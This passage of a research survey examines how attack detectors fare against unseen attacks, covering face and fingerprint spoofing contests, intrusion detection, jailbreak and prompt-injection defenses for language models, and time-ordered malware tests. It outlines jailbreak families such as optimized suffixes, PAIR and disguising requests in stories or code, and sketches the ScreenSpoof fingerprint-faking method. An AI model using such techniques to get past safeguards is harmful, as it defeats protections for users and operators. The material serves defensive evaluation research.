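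Without retraining, the detectors had equal error rates from 1.95% to 28.4% on nylon masks. The best detector for masks worn over the face was only third best for masks worn on the back of the head. The 28.4% is an average over four versions of one detector, each trained on a different combination of older datasets, with a standard deviation of 32 points. For that detector, the choice of training data apparently mattered more than any property of nylon. The results are encouraging for the better detectors, but these equal error rates depend on a threshold set using nylon masks.

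### Training on genuine faces alone

A two-class detector learns from both genuine faces and fakes, and it can overfit to the fakes in its training data. A one-class detector avoids this by training only on genuine faces. In an early comparison, *On Effectiveness of Anomaly Detection Approaches against Unseen Presentation Attacks* (Nikisins, Mohammadi and Anjos, 2018) combined three public datasets and found that one-class detectors generalized better to unseen attacks than two-class detectors.

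Liu and colleagues objected to one-class detectors, arguing that known fakes carry useful information about unknown ones and that earlier researchers had tested these detectors only on prints and replays. On three older collections of prints and replays, a one-class detector ranked a random genuine face above a random unseen fake 78.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for an older two-class detector and 95.9% for their tree network. But the detectors also used different image features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on fakes.

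More recent one-class detectors have done better. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, trained theirs on live faces from one collection and tested it on all 14 spoof types in SiW-Mv2. Their detector uses a model that, like CLIP, places images and phrases in a common space. It learns one description close to the genuine faces and 12 others far from them and from each other, to cover different kinds of spoof. It then checks whether a new image is closer to the genuine description or to the spoof descriptions.

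The average error was 18.89%, against 26.23% for the best earlier one-class method they tried. Two one-class methods from 2018 and 2020 did no better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues also trained a two-class detector on live faces and fakes, leaving out the type under test each time. Its error averaged 30.01% and was higher than the one-class detector's on 12 of the 14 types. This favors one-class training, but the two-class method was a general technique for adapting image models, and a specialized spoof detector might have done better. The much lower errors in the table above don't show which kind of training is better either, because they come from training and testing on the same collection, with the same cameras and rooms.

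Detectors trained without fakes still had trouble with fakes that resemble live faces. Jiang and colleagues' detector had an average error of 1.5% on mannequins but 38.1% on obfuscation makeup and 40.5% on funny eye glasses. Fang and colleagues' impossibility results, which cover genuine inputs and attacks that overlap, apply most directly to such fakes.

One-class detectors may also use more information about attacks than their name implies. Jiang and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge of spoofing to guide their 12 descriptions. *SLIP* (2025) describes a detector that trains only on live faces but uses written prompts about photo and print attacks. It was then tested on unseen prints, replays and masks, so the prompts covered some of the attacks in the test. A claim to detect unseen attacks is weaker when the attack's name is part of the design.

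*Unsupervised Feature Disentanglement and Augmentation Network for One-class Face Anti-spoofing* (2025), which generates artificial features to represent unseen fakes, reports results comparable to those of the best two-class detectors. The evidence supports little more than parity between one-class and two-class training. Two-class training helps when the next attack resembles known fakes, and one-class training helps when genuine faces are consistent and the attack differs clearly from them, but a builder can't know beforehand which will apply.

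### Secret fakes in fingerprint competitions

In LivDet, a fingerprint competition held every two years since 2009, teams submit finished programs and the organizers test them on images the teams haven't seen. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organizers made the test less predictable over time. In the first three competitions, the fakes were made from much the same materials each time, and teams may have tuned their programs to recognize them. In 2015 the organizers added materials to the test that were missing from the training data, including a liquid form of the silicone rubber Ecoflex. From 2017 on, they used entirely different materials for training and testing.

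The three best programs missed an average of 6.89% of fakes in 2015, 4.97% in 2017 and 4.75% in 2019, but 27.02% in 2021.

*LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which the organizers gave teams only fakes from pressed molds for training. Volunteers make these molds by pressing a finger into a soft material, and most fakes had been made this way until then. The test included both pressed-mold fakes and fakes made with ScreenSpoof, a method that needs much less help from the victim. The attacker photographs a fingerprint left on a smartphone screen, enhances the picture, prints a negative on a transparent sheet and uses the sheet as a mold.

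The two test sets used the same casting materials and scanners, so comparing them isolates the effect of the new molds fairly well. On the Dermalog scanner, one program missed 0.18% of the fakes from pressed molds and 59.06% of the ScreenSpoof fakes. All ten programs that combined spoof detection with fingerprint matching did worse on ScreenSpoof with that scanner. On the other scanner, made by Green Bit, seven did worse and three did better. One of those three missed 25.42% of the pressed-mold fakes but only 3.28% of the ScreenSpoof fakes. Casula and colleagues call the overall drop unexpected and conclude that attackers can vary the way they make a fake as well as the material.

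The three best programs also missed 17.13% of the fakes from pressed molds, far more than in 2019, so ScreenSpoof wasn't the only cause. Micheletto and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data, for once, contained no glue-like material. The two glue-like materials in the test were the hardest to detect. This fits the pattern in the face experiments, where an unseen fake is easier to catch if the training data include a similar one. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) likewise attributes poor generalization in a face competition to missing attack types.

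The organizers of LivDet 2025 supplied no training data, so each team had to find its own and declare the sources. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers wanted to discourage programs narrowly tuned to the benchmark. Three teams entered programs for ordinary contact scanners. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which the complete system, combining spoof detection and matching, rejected the right person's real finger.

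| Program | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Genuine prints rejected as fakes (BPCER) | Right finger rejected by complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 7.5% | 99.7% |
| jiiov | 27.3% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Derm C | 96.2% | 1.0% | 18.8% |

UNIFESP's spoof detector missed the fewest fakes and was usable on its own, though strict. But the complete system rejected almost every legitimate user. The organizers suspect a mismatch between the spoof detector and the matching program.

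Derm C's 96.2% reveals little about unseen attacks, because the program probably had a problem with its settings or software. Its results on ordinary fakes differed sharply between the competition's two challenges. In the first, it missed about 98% of the fakes from pressed molds on both scanners. In the other, it missed only 1.2% of them on one scanner and 3.3% on the other, while it missed 40.3% and 57.5% of the ScreenSpoof fakes. Orrù and colleagues don't explain the difference between the challenges.

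Letting the teams choose their data made the test more realistic but made it less clear which attacks were unseen. Latex and Elmer's glue had both appeared in earlier competitions, and ScreenSpoof had been public for years. Two teams used data from LivDet 2021, though the organizers don't record whether this included the ScreenSpoof fakes. UNIFESP's declared data ended with 2017, before ScreenSpoof was published. Yet on the Green Bit scanner, UNIFESP missed 28.2% of ScreenSpoof fakes while jiiov missed 49.3%, and both rejected about 2% of genuine prints. More recent data evidently don't guarantee better detection of a newer attack.

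A detector can fail on new equipment even when the attacks are familiar. LivDet 2025 also included a test on smartphone photographs of fingers, which one program entered. It was at least 95% accurate on phones whose cameras, according to the team's technical report, also appeared in its training data. On a Huawei phone whose camera was not in the training data, it rejected 93.5% of genuine fingers and accepted 0.1% of fakes.

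### What a secret attack adds

Competitions in detecting spoofed voices separate known from unknown attacks more systematically. In the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, the main series, the synthetic and converted speech used for training came from six methods. The test used 13 methods, two familiar and 11 new, so the organizers could compare performance on the two groups. ASVspoof 5, in 2024, used eight attacks for training, eight others for development and 16 for the final test, so teams could tune on attacks they hadn't trained on without using the final ones. Some of the final attacks also altered the audio in ways computed to fool detectors. Teams that could use outside data and large pretrained speech models did much better than teams restricted to the official data, which again raises the question of what those models had been trained on.

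A secret attack from outside has two advantages over leave-one-out. Builders can't tune their detectors on results they don't have, and the outsider may vary something the builders had treated as fixed. LivDet's results from 2017 and 2019 showed that good programs could handle new casting materials, but ScreenSpoof then showed that this success didn't extend to new fakes in general. No split of the 2019 fakes into training and test sets could have revealed this, because none of them came from a photograph of a phone screen.

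But the organizers still have to think of the attack and make it work, so a good score against a withheld spoof type may mean only that the spoofs were weak. For LivDet 2013, they lifted fingerprints with magnetic powder, and Micheletto and colleagues judged the resulting fakes to be far from a real threat. If the organizers had used those fakes again in 2021, the programs would probably have seemed able to detect fakes made from fingerprints taken without the victim's help.

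ScreenSpoof was also not fully secret, because the organizers had described it in a 2020 paper. A team that followed their work could have prepared for it. Organizers can surprise teams with a given spoof type only once, and a competition held every two years allows few such surprises, so the results are weak evidence of how a detector will do against the next one.

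## Withholding attack families in jailbreak and malware research

Computer-security researchers began testing detectors on withheld attacks about a decade before the first LivDet competition. Security researchers now do the same with families of jailbreaks and malware. A family is an attack class whose members share a technique or, in malware, an origin.

### Two earlier experiments

In 1998 the US defense research agency, DARPA, sponsored a comparison of intrusion detectors, which monitor computers and networks for signs of a break-in. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the traffic of a government site and launched more than 300 instances of 38 attacks against it. Six research groups received seven weeks of this data for training, then ran their systems on two more weeks, which included attacks missing from the training data.

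In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), Lippmann, Fried and colleagues report that the best systems caught 63% to 93% of familiar attacks at ten false alarms a day, but missed roughly half of the new attacks that shut down a service or let an outsider break in. The team repeated the evaluation in 1999 with 58 attack types, ten of which got past every system. One reason was that signatures, the rules written to match old attacks, didn't fit the new ones.

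McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had not shown that its simulated traffic resembled real traffic. Mahoney and Chan (2003) then found a flaw in the 1999 data. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many more routers it can pass through. The values 126 and 253 appeared only in attack traffic, while most ordinary traffic had 127 or 254. A detector that learned this difference from old attacks could have caught new ones too, without learning anything about break-ins.

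Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Researchers usually defended classifiers by adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images that an attack has altered, and then tested them on the same kind of alteration. Kang and colleagues added new attacks, including some that imitate fog, snow and compression damage. They also proposed a measure called unforeseen attack robustness (UAR). For a given attack,

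UAR is 100 times the sum of the defense's accuracies at six attack strengths, divided by the sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against that attack at the same strengths.

A score of 50 means the defense is half as accurate as one trained for the attack. Some attacks are hard even for a defense trained for them, and dividing by that defense's accuracy separates this difficulty from the effect of surprise. Kang and colleagues found that training a classifier against one or several kinds of alteration did not protect it against unforeseen kinds.

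### Jailbreak defenses tested on other families

Recent results for jailbreaks look much better. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that strengthens or weakens the output of a fifth of a language model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The defense doesn't change the model's weights, and it can learn these adjustments from only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

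The tests covered five models and nine kinds of attack, with 235 prompts of each kind. One kind was undisguised harmful requests, and another was jailbreaks written by people. Six used text strings optimized by computer to make a model comply. In the ninth, called PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the target's answers.

When the harmful training examples came from three of these kinds, the defended models rejected an average of 96.58% of the attack prompts and refused 10.08% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When the examples were all plain requests, the models rejected 96.44% of the attack prompts and refused 10.32% of the harmless questions. Without the defense, the same models refused an average of 8.6% of the harmless questions.

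Both averages include kinds of attack used in training, and the undefended models already rejected 71% of the attack prompts. Leaving out the plain requests gives a fairer comparison. On the other eight kinds, the version trained on plain requests rejected 96.1%, against 68.8% for the undefended models, although its training examples contained no jailbreaks.

A UAR-style comparison also favors the defense. The defense rejected 94.4% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests, and 98.9% after training on human-written jailbreaks. But Obidov and colleagues had tuned its settings on a validation set that included both human-written and optimized jailbreaks, so even the version trained on plain requests benefited somewhat from jailbreak examples.

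Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, train a model to reason about how a prompt might disguise a request. They derived 21 basic manipulations from 13 known jailbreak techniques. These manipulations, which they call meta-operations, include replacing words and translating them. The model first learns to recognize the meta-operations from worked examples. A second training stage rewards it for correct and consistent reasoning, with a bonus for proposing manipulations not on the list.

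They tested three attacks that the list covers and four that it does not. On three models and two sets of harmful goals, the four unseen attacks succeeded on 45% to 94% of prompts without a defense and on 1.9% to 6.3% with the defense, as judged by the language model GPT-4o. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, refusals fell from 11.9% to 6.9% on one model and from 15.1% to 8.2% on another, so the defense didn't lower the attacks' success rates by refusing more.

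The gains depended on which families the training covered. In a further experiment, Pu and colleagues drew the meta-operations from two or three of five attacks and tested the model on the rest. Training on two attacks that wrap a request in a story or in program code worked especially well against the others, while training on PAIR and an attack that scrambles text worked less well. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between attacks, since one of the withheld attacks also hides its request inside something that looks like code. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) withheld one type of jailbreak at a time from a text classifier and similarly found that the classifier was less likely to detect jailbreaks with more distinct strategies.

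### Random splits and withheld families

Malware researchers have directly compared withholding families with splitting the data at random. *Drebin* (2014), by Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, describes a detector for Android apps that learns from features such as the permissions an app requests. The team divided 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps at random into training and test sets, so most families appeared in both. The detector caught 94% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless apps.

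They then limited how many examples of a given family the detector trained on. It detected the family poorly with no examples but caught about 90% on average with ten, because many members of a family are lightly modified copies of one another. The 94% therefore mostly measures how well the detector recognizes families it was trained on.

Classifiers for malicious prompts show a similar gap. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts. They contained plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless text and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email. The classifiers used a language model's internal activations. When Fomin split the prompts randomly between training and testing, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.996, meaning it ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of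 the time. When Fomin withheld one collection at a time from training, the AUC fell to 0.912.

Like DARPA's packet counters, a prompt's collection could reveal whether it was malicious. A separate classifier identified the collection 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier might learn, for example, that anything formatted like an email from the Enron archive is safe. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts fully explain the gap, because removing 14 features that seemed to work this way barely changed the result.

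### Where one family ends and another begins

As in the face experiments, all these results depend on how researchers group the attacks. Suppose a collection has 100 jailbreak prompts of each of five kinds: playing a character, writing a film script, two ways of encoding a message, and emotional appeals. The first two kinds are similar, and so are the two encodings. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the prompts in a withheld family if it was trained on a similar kind, and 40% otherwise.

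| Grouping of the same 500 prompts | Families | Average detection when each family is withheld in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Character, script, code A, code B, emotional appeals | 5 | 84% |
| Role-play, codes, emotional appeals | 3 | 40% |
| Character, script, code A, code B, appeals to pity, appeals to urgency | 6 | 95% |

With five families, four have a relative in the training data and only emotional appeals do not, so the average is (4 × 95% + 40%) / 5, or 84%. The average would fall to 40% if the researchers merged the related families, because no family would then have a relative, and rise to 95% if they split the emotional appeals, because every family would then have one. Neither change would alter the prompts or the detector's design.

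Fomin's experiments show that regrouping can matter this much with real prompts, though it doesn't always. The plain harmful requests came from two similar collections. Accuracy on these requests was 71.1% when Fomin withheld one collection at a time and 44.6% when he withheld both together. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%.

The nine kinds of attack in Obidov and colleagues' study also overlap. Six of them optimize strings of text and are variations on one idea, and one of these, GCG-M, extends another, GCG. The version of the defense trained only on GCG rejected 98.3% of prompts from the other five optimized attacks and 92.3% of PAIR prompts. The average is 97.3% if those five and PAIR all count as unseen families, but if the five are treated as relatives of GCG, only PAIR's 92.3% measures performance on an unseen family. PAIR also got past the undefended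 models more often, so its difference from GCG may only partly explain the lower rejection rate.

Near-perfect scores are especially hard to interpret. In *BASIS* (2026), a detector trained on any one of six types of prompt injection ranked every attack of the other five types above every clean input. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld, in turn, each of four families of attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions, and reported an average detection rate of 99.98% with no false alarms. The scores alone don't show whether these detectors learned something general about attacks or whether the families are so similar that learning one amounts to learning them all.

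Some researchers withhold languages or attacker goals instead of attack techniques. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) reports that a detector trained without three of its ten languages still caught over 97% of jailbreaks in those three. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) withholds the attacker's goals, so the test prompts cover kinds of harm missing from the reference data. New languages and goals are real problems for a deployed filter, but a detector that handles both can still fail against a new way of disguising a request.

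Withholding a family of prompts from a defense is easier than keeping the designers' knowledge of attacks out of it. Pu and colleagues describe their four unseen attacks as work from 2025 that their meta-operations don't cover, but they had to know about the attacks to decide that. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques. If so, a designer who has read the literature already knows most of what the next family will contain, and a withheld family is a reasonable stand-in for an unknown one. That reasoning would not apply to an attack built on a new principle.

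### Defenses that train on no jailbreaks

A test on unseen families is better evidence when the defense has used no jailbreak examples. Training on jailbreaks can teach a defense their accidental features. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes models that, after such training, rejected a harmless prompt because of a single inserted word associated with attacks. A defense that never trains on jailbreaks, like a one-class spoof detector, can't overfit to such features. Every family in the test is also unseen, however the researchers draw the boundaries between families, so the defense can't succeed by having trained on a close relative.

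In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind for models that accept images as well as text. They trained a small classifier at each layer of the model on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, none of them jailbreaks. Each classifier estimates how strongly that layer represents the input as unsafe. A second network learns the usual pattern of these estimates from 320 safe inputs, and the detector flags any input whose estimates depart from that pattern.

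On three models and five kinds of jailbreak, the classifiers' AUC was never below 0.9997. An earlier detector that also reads internal activations had an AUC as low as 0.34. The safe training inputs came from a set of questions about pictures and the unsafe ones from a list of harmful requests, so the classifiers could have learned accidental differences between the two sources, as Fomin's did. But they seem unlikely to have learned features specific to any one jailbreak.

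*Steering Beyond the Support* describes a defense trained on simulated internal states that a jailbreak might produce, without any real jailbreak techniques. Across three models and six attack families, the defense kept attack success mostly below 5%.

A retest of another such detector gives reason for caution. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK, which tracks whether a prompt looks more like harmless or harmful reference prompts as it passes through a model's layers. The reference prompts include plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks. On the language model Llama 2, MTK had an average AUC of 0.94 over ten kinds of jailbreak.

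*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested MTK on four models and 12 attack families. The researchers first set the thresholds to reject 5% of harmless prompts in a curated collection of instructions, but MTK then rejected 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users. After they reset the thresholds on real users' prompts, MTK caught an average of 55% to 74% of jailbreaks, depending on the model. With thresholds that rejected about 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 13% to 37%.

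Results for single families varied far more. One family attaches an optimized string to a fixed template. MTK caught 0.2% of these prompts on Llama 3 and 100% on Mistral, although its AUC was above 0.9 on both. AUC can be high even when detection is low if the attacks score above most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama 2, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% would have increased detection of this family from 11% to 100%. A much simpler check, which flags improbable text, caught all of these prompts on three of the four models.

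Detection also depended on the choice of reference prompts. On Mistral, drawing a different random set could move detection of the same family anywhere from 0% to 100%. The setting released with MTK ranked first or second by average AUC among about 50 random settings on each of the four models. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the settings. But the choice of settings can fit a detector to its test families even if the training data contains no jailbreaks, which weakens the argument that such a detector has nothing to overfit.

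They also tried replacing 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with examples modeled on the troublesome family. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of that family got worse, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A builder who patches a detector against the latest attack may therefore make it worse against the next one, and would have to rerun the tests on every other family to find out.

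### What these tests leave out

Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detectors. Fomin warns that withholding a collection doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who tries to evade the classifier. In 2025, before either study appeared, researchers who adapted their attacks broke 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Pu and colleagues tested only single prompts, so their results don't cover attacks spread over a long conversation.

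Several of these defenses assume that a model's internal activations indicate that a request is harmful even when a jailbreak gets the model to comply. Tests on withheld families have not yet challenged this assumption much. Liang and colleagues found traces of the harm in the activations for all five kinds of attack they tried. If an attack left no such traces, these defenses would have little to detect. Adding more families that leave the same traces would raise confidence in the defenses without testing that case.

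## Training on the past and testing on the future

In the experiments above, a researcher or contest organizer chose which attacks would count as new. Time-ordered tests instead use attacks that real attackers produced after the training period. Malware researchers can run these tests because large archives record when each app or file appeared.

### How a random split leaks the future

Suppose a malware family appears in June 2016 and has 200 members by December. If researchers put a random two-thirds of their collection into the training set, much as Drebin's developers did, the detector trains on about 133 members of the family and is tested on the other 67. A detector in use when the family appeared would have had none to train on. Since Drebin needed only about ten examples to recognize most of a family, the random split makes the test far easier than the real task.

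Withholding the whole family from training only partly solves the problem, because the training set can still contain later families that copied its methods. It can also contain later harmless apps, from which the detector can learn what ordinary software will look like in a year or two.

### Three rules and a measure

*TESSERACT* (2018) introduced a stricter procedure for Android malware, and Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) applied it to a larger collection in an extended version of the paper. It has three rules:

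1. Every app in the training set is older than every app in the test set.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps date from the same time.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in real use.

Without the second rule, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones. If all the malware predates a new Android function, for example, any app that uses the function looks harmless. Breaking the rule doesn't always raise the score. When Kan and colleagues broke it on purpose, Drebin did worse than in the proper test.

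The third rule matters because researchers usually score detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector flags. F1 is low if either is low. Suppose a detector flags 80% of malware and 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 malicious apps and 5 harmless ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89 although the detector hasn't changed. Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps range from about 6% to 16%, and Kan and colleagues chose 10%.

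To summarize performance over a long test, they use the area under time (AUT). If P(k) is the detector's score in month k and the test lasts N months, then

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] · the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2.

A detector that is perfect every month has an AUT of 1. If a detector's F1 is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40 in four successive months, the averages of neighboring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55, and the mean of those averages gives an AUT of about 0.72. The same four scores in reverse order would give the same AUT, so anyone deciding when to retrain a detector also needs the monthly scores.

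### How far published detectors fell

Kan and colleagues collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on the 2014 apps, then tested both on apps from the next four years without retraining. For comparison, they also tested both the ordinary way, by randomly splitting the whole collection into ten parts and using each in turn as the test set.

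| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (F1) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| First year after training (AUT) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second year | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third year | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth year | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The decline was uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months, 0.55 in the second-to-last three, and 0.14 in the last three.

Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and flagged 3,201 harmless ones. Kan and colleagues reduced the misses to 5,878 by training on a set that was 95% malware, but false alarms rose to 48,891. The detector flagged more apps of both kinds, which is the same trade-off as lowering a threshold.

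Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, repeated this kind of test over 13 years of apps. They trained six published detectors on two years of apps and tested them on the next two, then moved the window forward a year and started again. On apps from Google Play, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps in the test, the detectors caught an average of 80.3% of malware in the first test year and 67.4% in the second. Between the two test years, the detection rate fell from 74.9% to 31.1% for detectors trained on apps from 2014 and 2015, but rose by two percentage points for those trained on apps from 2020 and 2021.

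The share of harmless apps that the detectors correctly passed fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 90.0%. Tegegn and Rubin infer that most of these detectors treat an app unlike anything in their training data as harmless. That is a bad default for a defense against unknown attacks. The detectors also tended to miss the same apps, so combining several of them would not have helped much.

A detector can also score well on later malware for superficial reasons. Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately naive detector that uses only package names. These are labels that programmers give to parts of their code, and they have no bearing on what the code does. On average, the detector's F1 was only about 5% below that of Drebin, the best of the six, and in one period it beat all of them. A detector can evidently recognize next year's malware by habits that attackers could easily drop but haven't yet had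 a reason to.

### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

Many researchers adopted the procedure. *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, by McFadden, Kan and colleagues, lists 61 papers that cited TESSERACT and corrected for time, 27 of which also corrected for the share of malware. But two studies can follow all three rules and still reach very different results.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two respected datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014 to 2018. They trained five detectors on one year at a time and tested them on the next. Every detector's average AUT was 0.16 to 0.20 lower on Transcendent. The best detector, HCC, averaged 0.91 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced those from 2014, while APIGraph showed no clear trend.

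Chow and colleagues traced such differences to five choices that the rules leave open:

- **The type of date.** APIGraph dates an app from its first submission to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through more than 70 antivirus scanners. Transcendent uses the date on which the app's code was last modified, which attackers can easily falsify.
- **The choice of years.** On Transcendent, a detector called MalScan scored 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53 in three one-year tests, well below Drebin each time. In the fourth it scored 0.83 and Drebin scored 0.80. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several periods.
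- **The app market.** HCC had an F1 of 0.81 when it trained and tested on Google Play apps, but 0.26 when the test apps came from other markets.
- **The labeling threshold.** APIGraph counts an app as malware if at least 15 scanners on VirusTotal flag it, while Transcendent requires only four. Rebuilding APIGraph with a threshold of two lowered HCC's AUT from 0.84 to 0.77.
- **The number of apps.** Neither dataset's creators explained why their sample was large enough to represent the whole population.

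The market effect can change a detector's score drastically. HCC's F1 was 0.94 when malware came from one group of markets and harmless apps from another. It fell to 0.08 when Chow and colleagues swapped the markets in the test set, so the detector had mostly learned to recognize where an app came from. APIGraph has a similar imbalance, with nearly all its harmless apps from Google Play and about 82% of its malware from an archive called VirusShare.

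Dates are harder to determine because old malware keeps coming back. An app made in 2015 may reappear in a market in 2018, when it is new to that market but not to a detector trained on apps from 2015. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date on which a market published the app. Tegegn and Rubin used the date in the app's code because earlier work had found it more reliable than VirusTotal's dates when it falls within plausible limits. Whether a test satisfies the first rule can therefore depend on which kind of date it uses.

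Chow and colleagues also built a collection of 196,450 apps from 2021 to 2023 that follows their recommendations. The best of the five detectors averaged an AUT of 0.46 on it. They reviewed 42 Android datasets, and 40 broke at least three of the recommendations. A larger benchmark, *LAMDA* (2025), covers over a million apps and 1,380 malware families from 2013 to 2025, but Chow and colleagues object that its size doesn't remove these biases.

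The labeling threshold is especially important for unknown attacks. Kan and colleagues labeled an app harmless if no scanner flagged it and malware if at least four did, and they left out everything in between. Malware that every scanner missed is therefore labeled harmless, and a detector that catches it is marked as raising a false alarm. Malware that only one or two scanners flag is left out of the test. Waiting a year or so before labeling helps, because the scanners catch up. Even then, the test counts as malware only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, and counts of zero-days found in the field have the same limit.

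### What a falling score combines

Researchers disagree about why malware detectors get worse over time. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) names new malware types and families as the most common source of change. It also lists shifts in which families are popular, and software updates that alter both malicious and harmless programs. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) instead attributes the change mainly to developments within existing families, such as new functions and better disguises.

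If new families cause most of the decline, a time-ordered test mostly measures performance on unseen classes. If modified versions of old families cause it, the test mostly measures performance on new instances of known classes, and a vendor might recover much of the loss by retraining on recent examples.

A single score can't separate these causes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware from families in its training data and 20% of malware from new families. If new families make up 30% of the malware in the first year, it catches 62% overall. If they make up 60% in the second year, it catches 44%. The overall rate drops by 18 points even though the rate for each group hasn't changed. In another dataset, the drop might come entirely from old families that have changed in ways that make them harder to detect.

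Drift can also fail to show up in a test. Tegegn and Rubin ran the same test with malware from VirusShare and harmless apps from elsewhere, and average detection fell by only 2.2 points between the two test years, compared with 12.9 points when all the apps came from Google Play. They suspect that differences between the two sources made the malware easy to spot however much it had evolved.

The clearest remedy is to report results separately for malware from old and new families. Chow and colleagues come close by measuring family overlap, the share of test malware whose family also appears in the training data. They acknowledge that researchers would need an agreed protocol to compare these figures. The grouping problem from the jailbreak experiments also applies here, because antivirus companies label families inconsistently and a family counts as new only if someone has named it separately.

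Time-ordered tests still have an advantage over tests that withhold attack families. Evaluators running a time-ordered test don't have to guess what the next attack will resemble, because the test uses attacks that real attackers produced during the period it covers.

### Setting unfamiliar files aside

Some researchers let a detector leave some apps unclassified instead of labeling every one malicious or harmless. Transcend was an early system of this kind, and *Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes its successor, Transcendent, after which the dataset above is named. Transcendent quarantines apps that the detector would probably misclassify so that an expert can examine them.

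It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with known ones. Suppose a detector labels a new app harmless. The system measures how poorly the app fits the harmless class and does the same for known harmless apps. If only 2 of 100 known apps fit as poorly as the new one, the label has little support, and a system with a 5% threshold quarantines the app.

Quarantine changes what the detector's score measures. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious apps, and the system then quarantines 10 of those it caught and 30 of those it missed. The detector catches 50 of the remaining 60, so its detection rate rises from 60% to 83%, but the new rate covers only malware that looked familiar enough to classify. McFadden and colleagues explain that the TESSERACT software leaves quarantined apps out of the performance results and reports how many there are in each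 period, because a growing quarantine is a sign that the detector is going out of date.

Judging such a system requires both numbers, along with the number of harmless apps in quarantine. A system that quarantined everything would never misclassify an app, but experts would have to classify every app themselves. It also matters whether apps are blocked or allowed to run while they wait, because blocking a harmless app inconveniences the user and letting a malicious one run gives the attacker time to act.

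Rejection helps against an unknown attack only if the attack looks unfamiliar, so it depends on the same kind of gap between attacks and ordinary inputs that Garov and Chaudhuri had to assume.

### Freezing a finished product

Researchers who split an archive by date often design their detectors after the test period is over. DetectBERT, one of the six detectors in Tegegn and Rubin's study, dates from 2024, but its earliest test used malware from 2013 and 2014. Its designers could have known about those attacks even though the training data left them out. Tegegn and Rubin found no correlation between a detector's release date and the periods in which it did well, so hindsight may have had little effect. Testers can rule out hindsight by freezing a finished product and testing it on malware that appears later.

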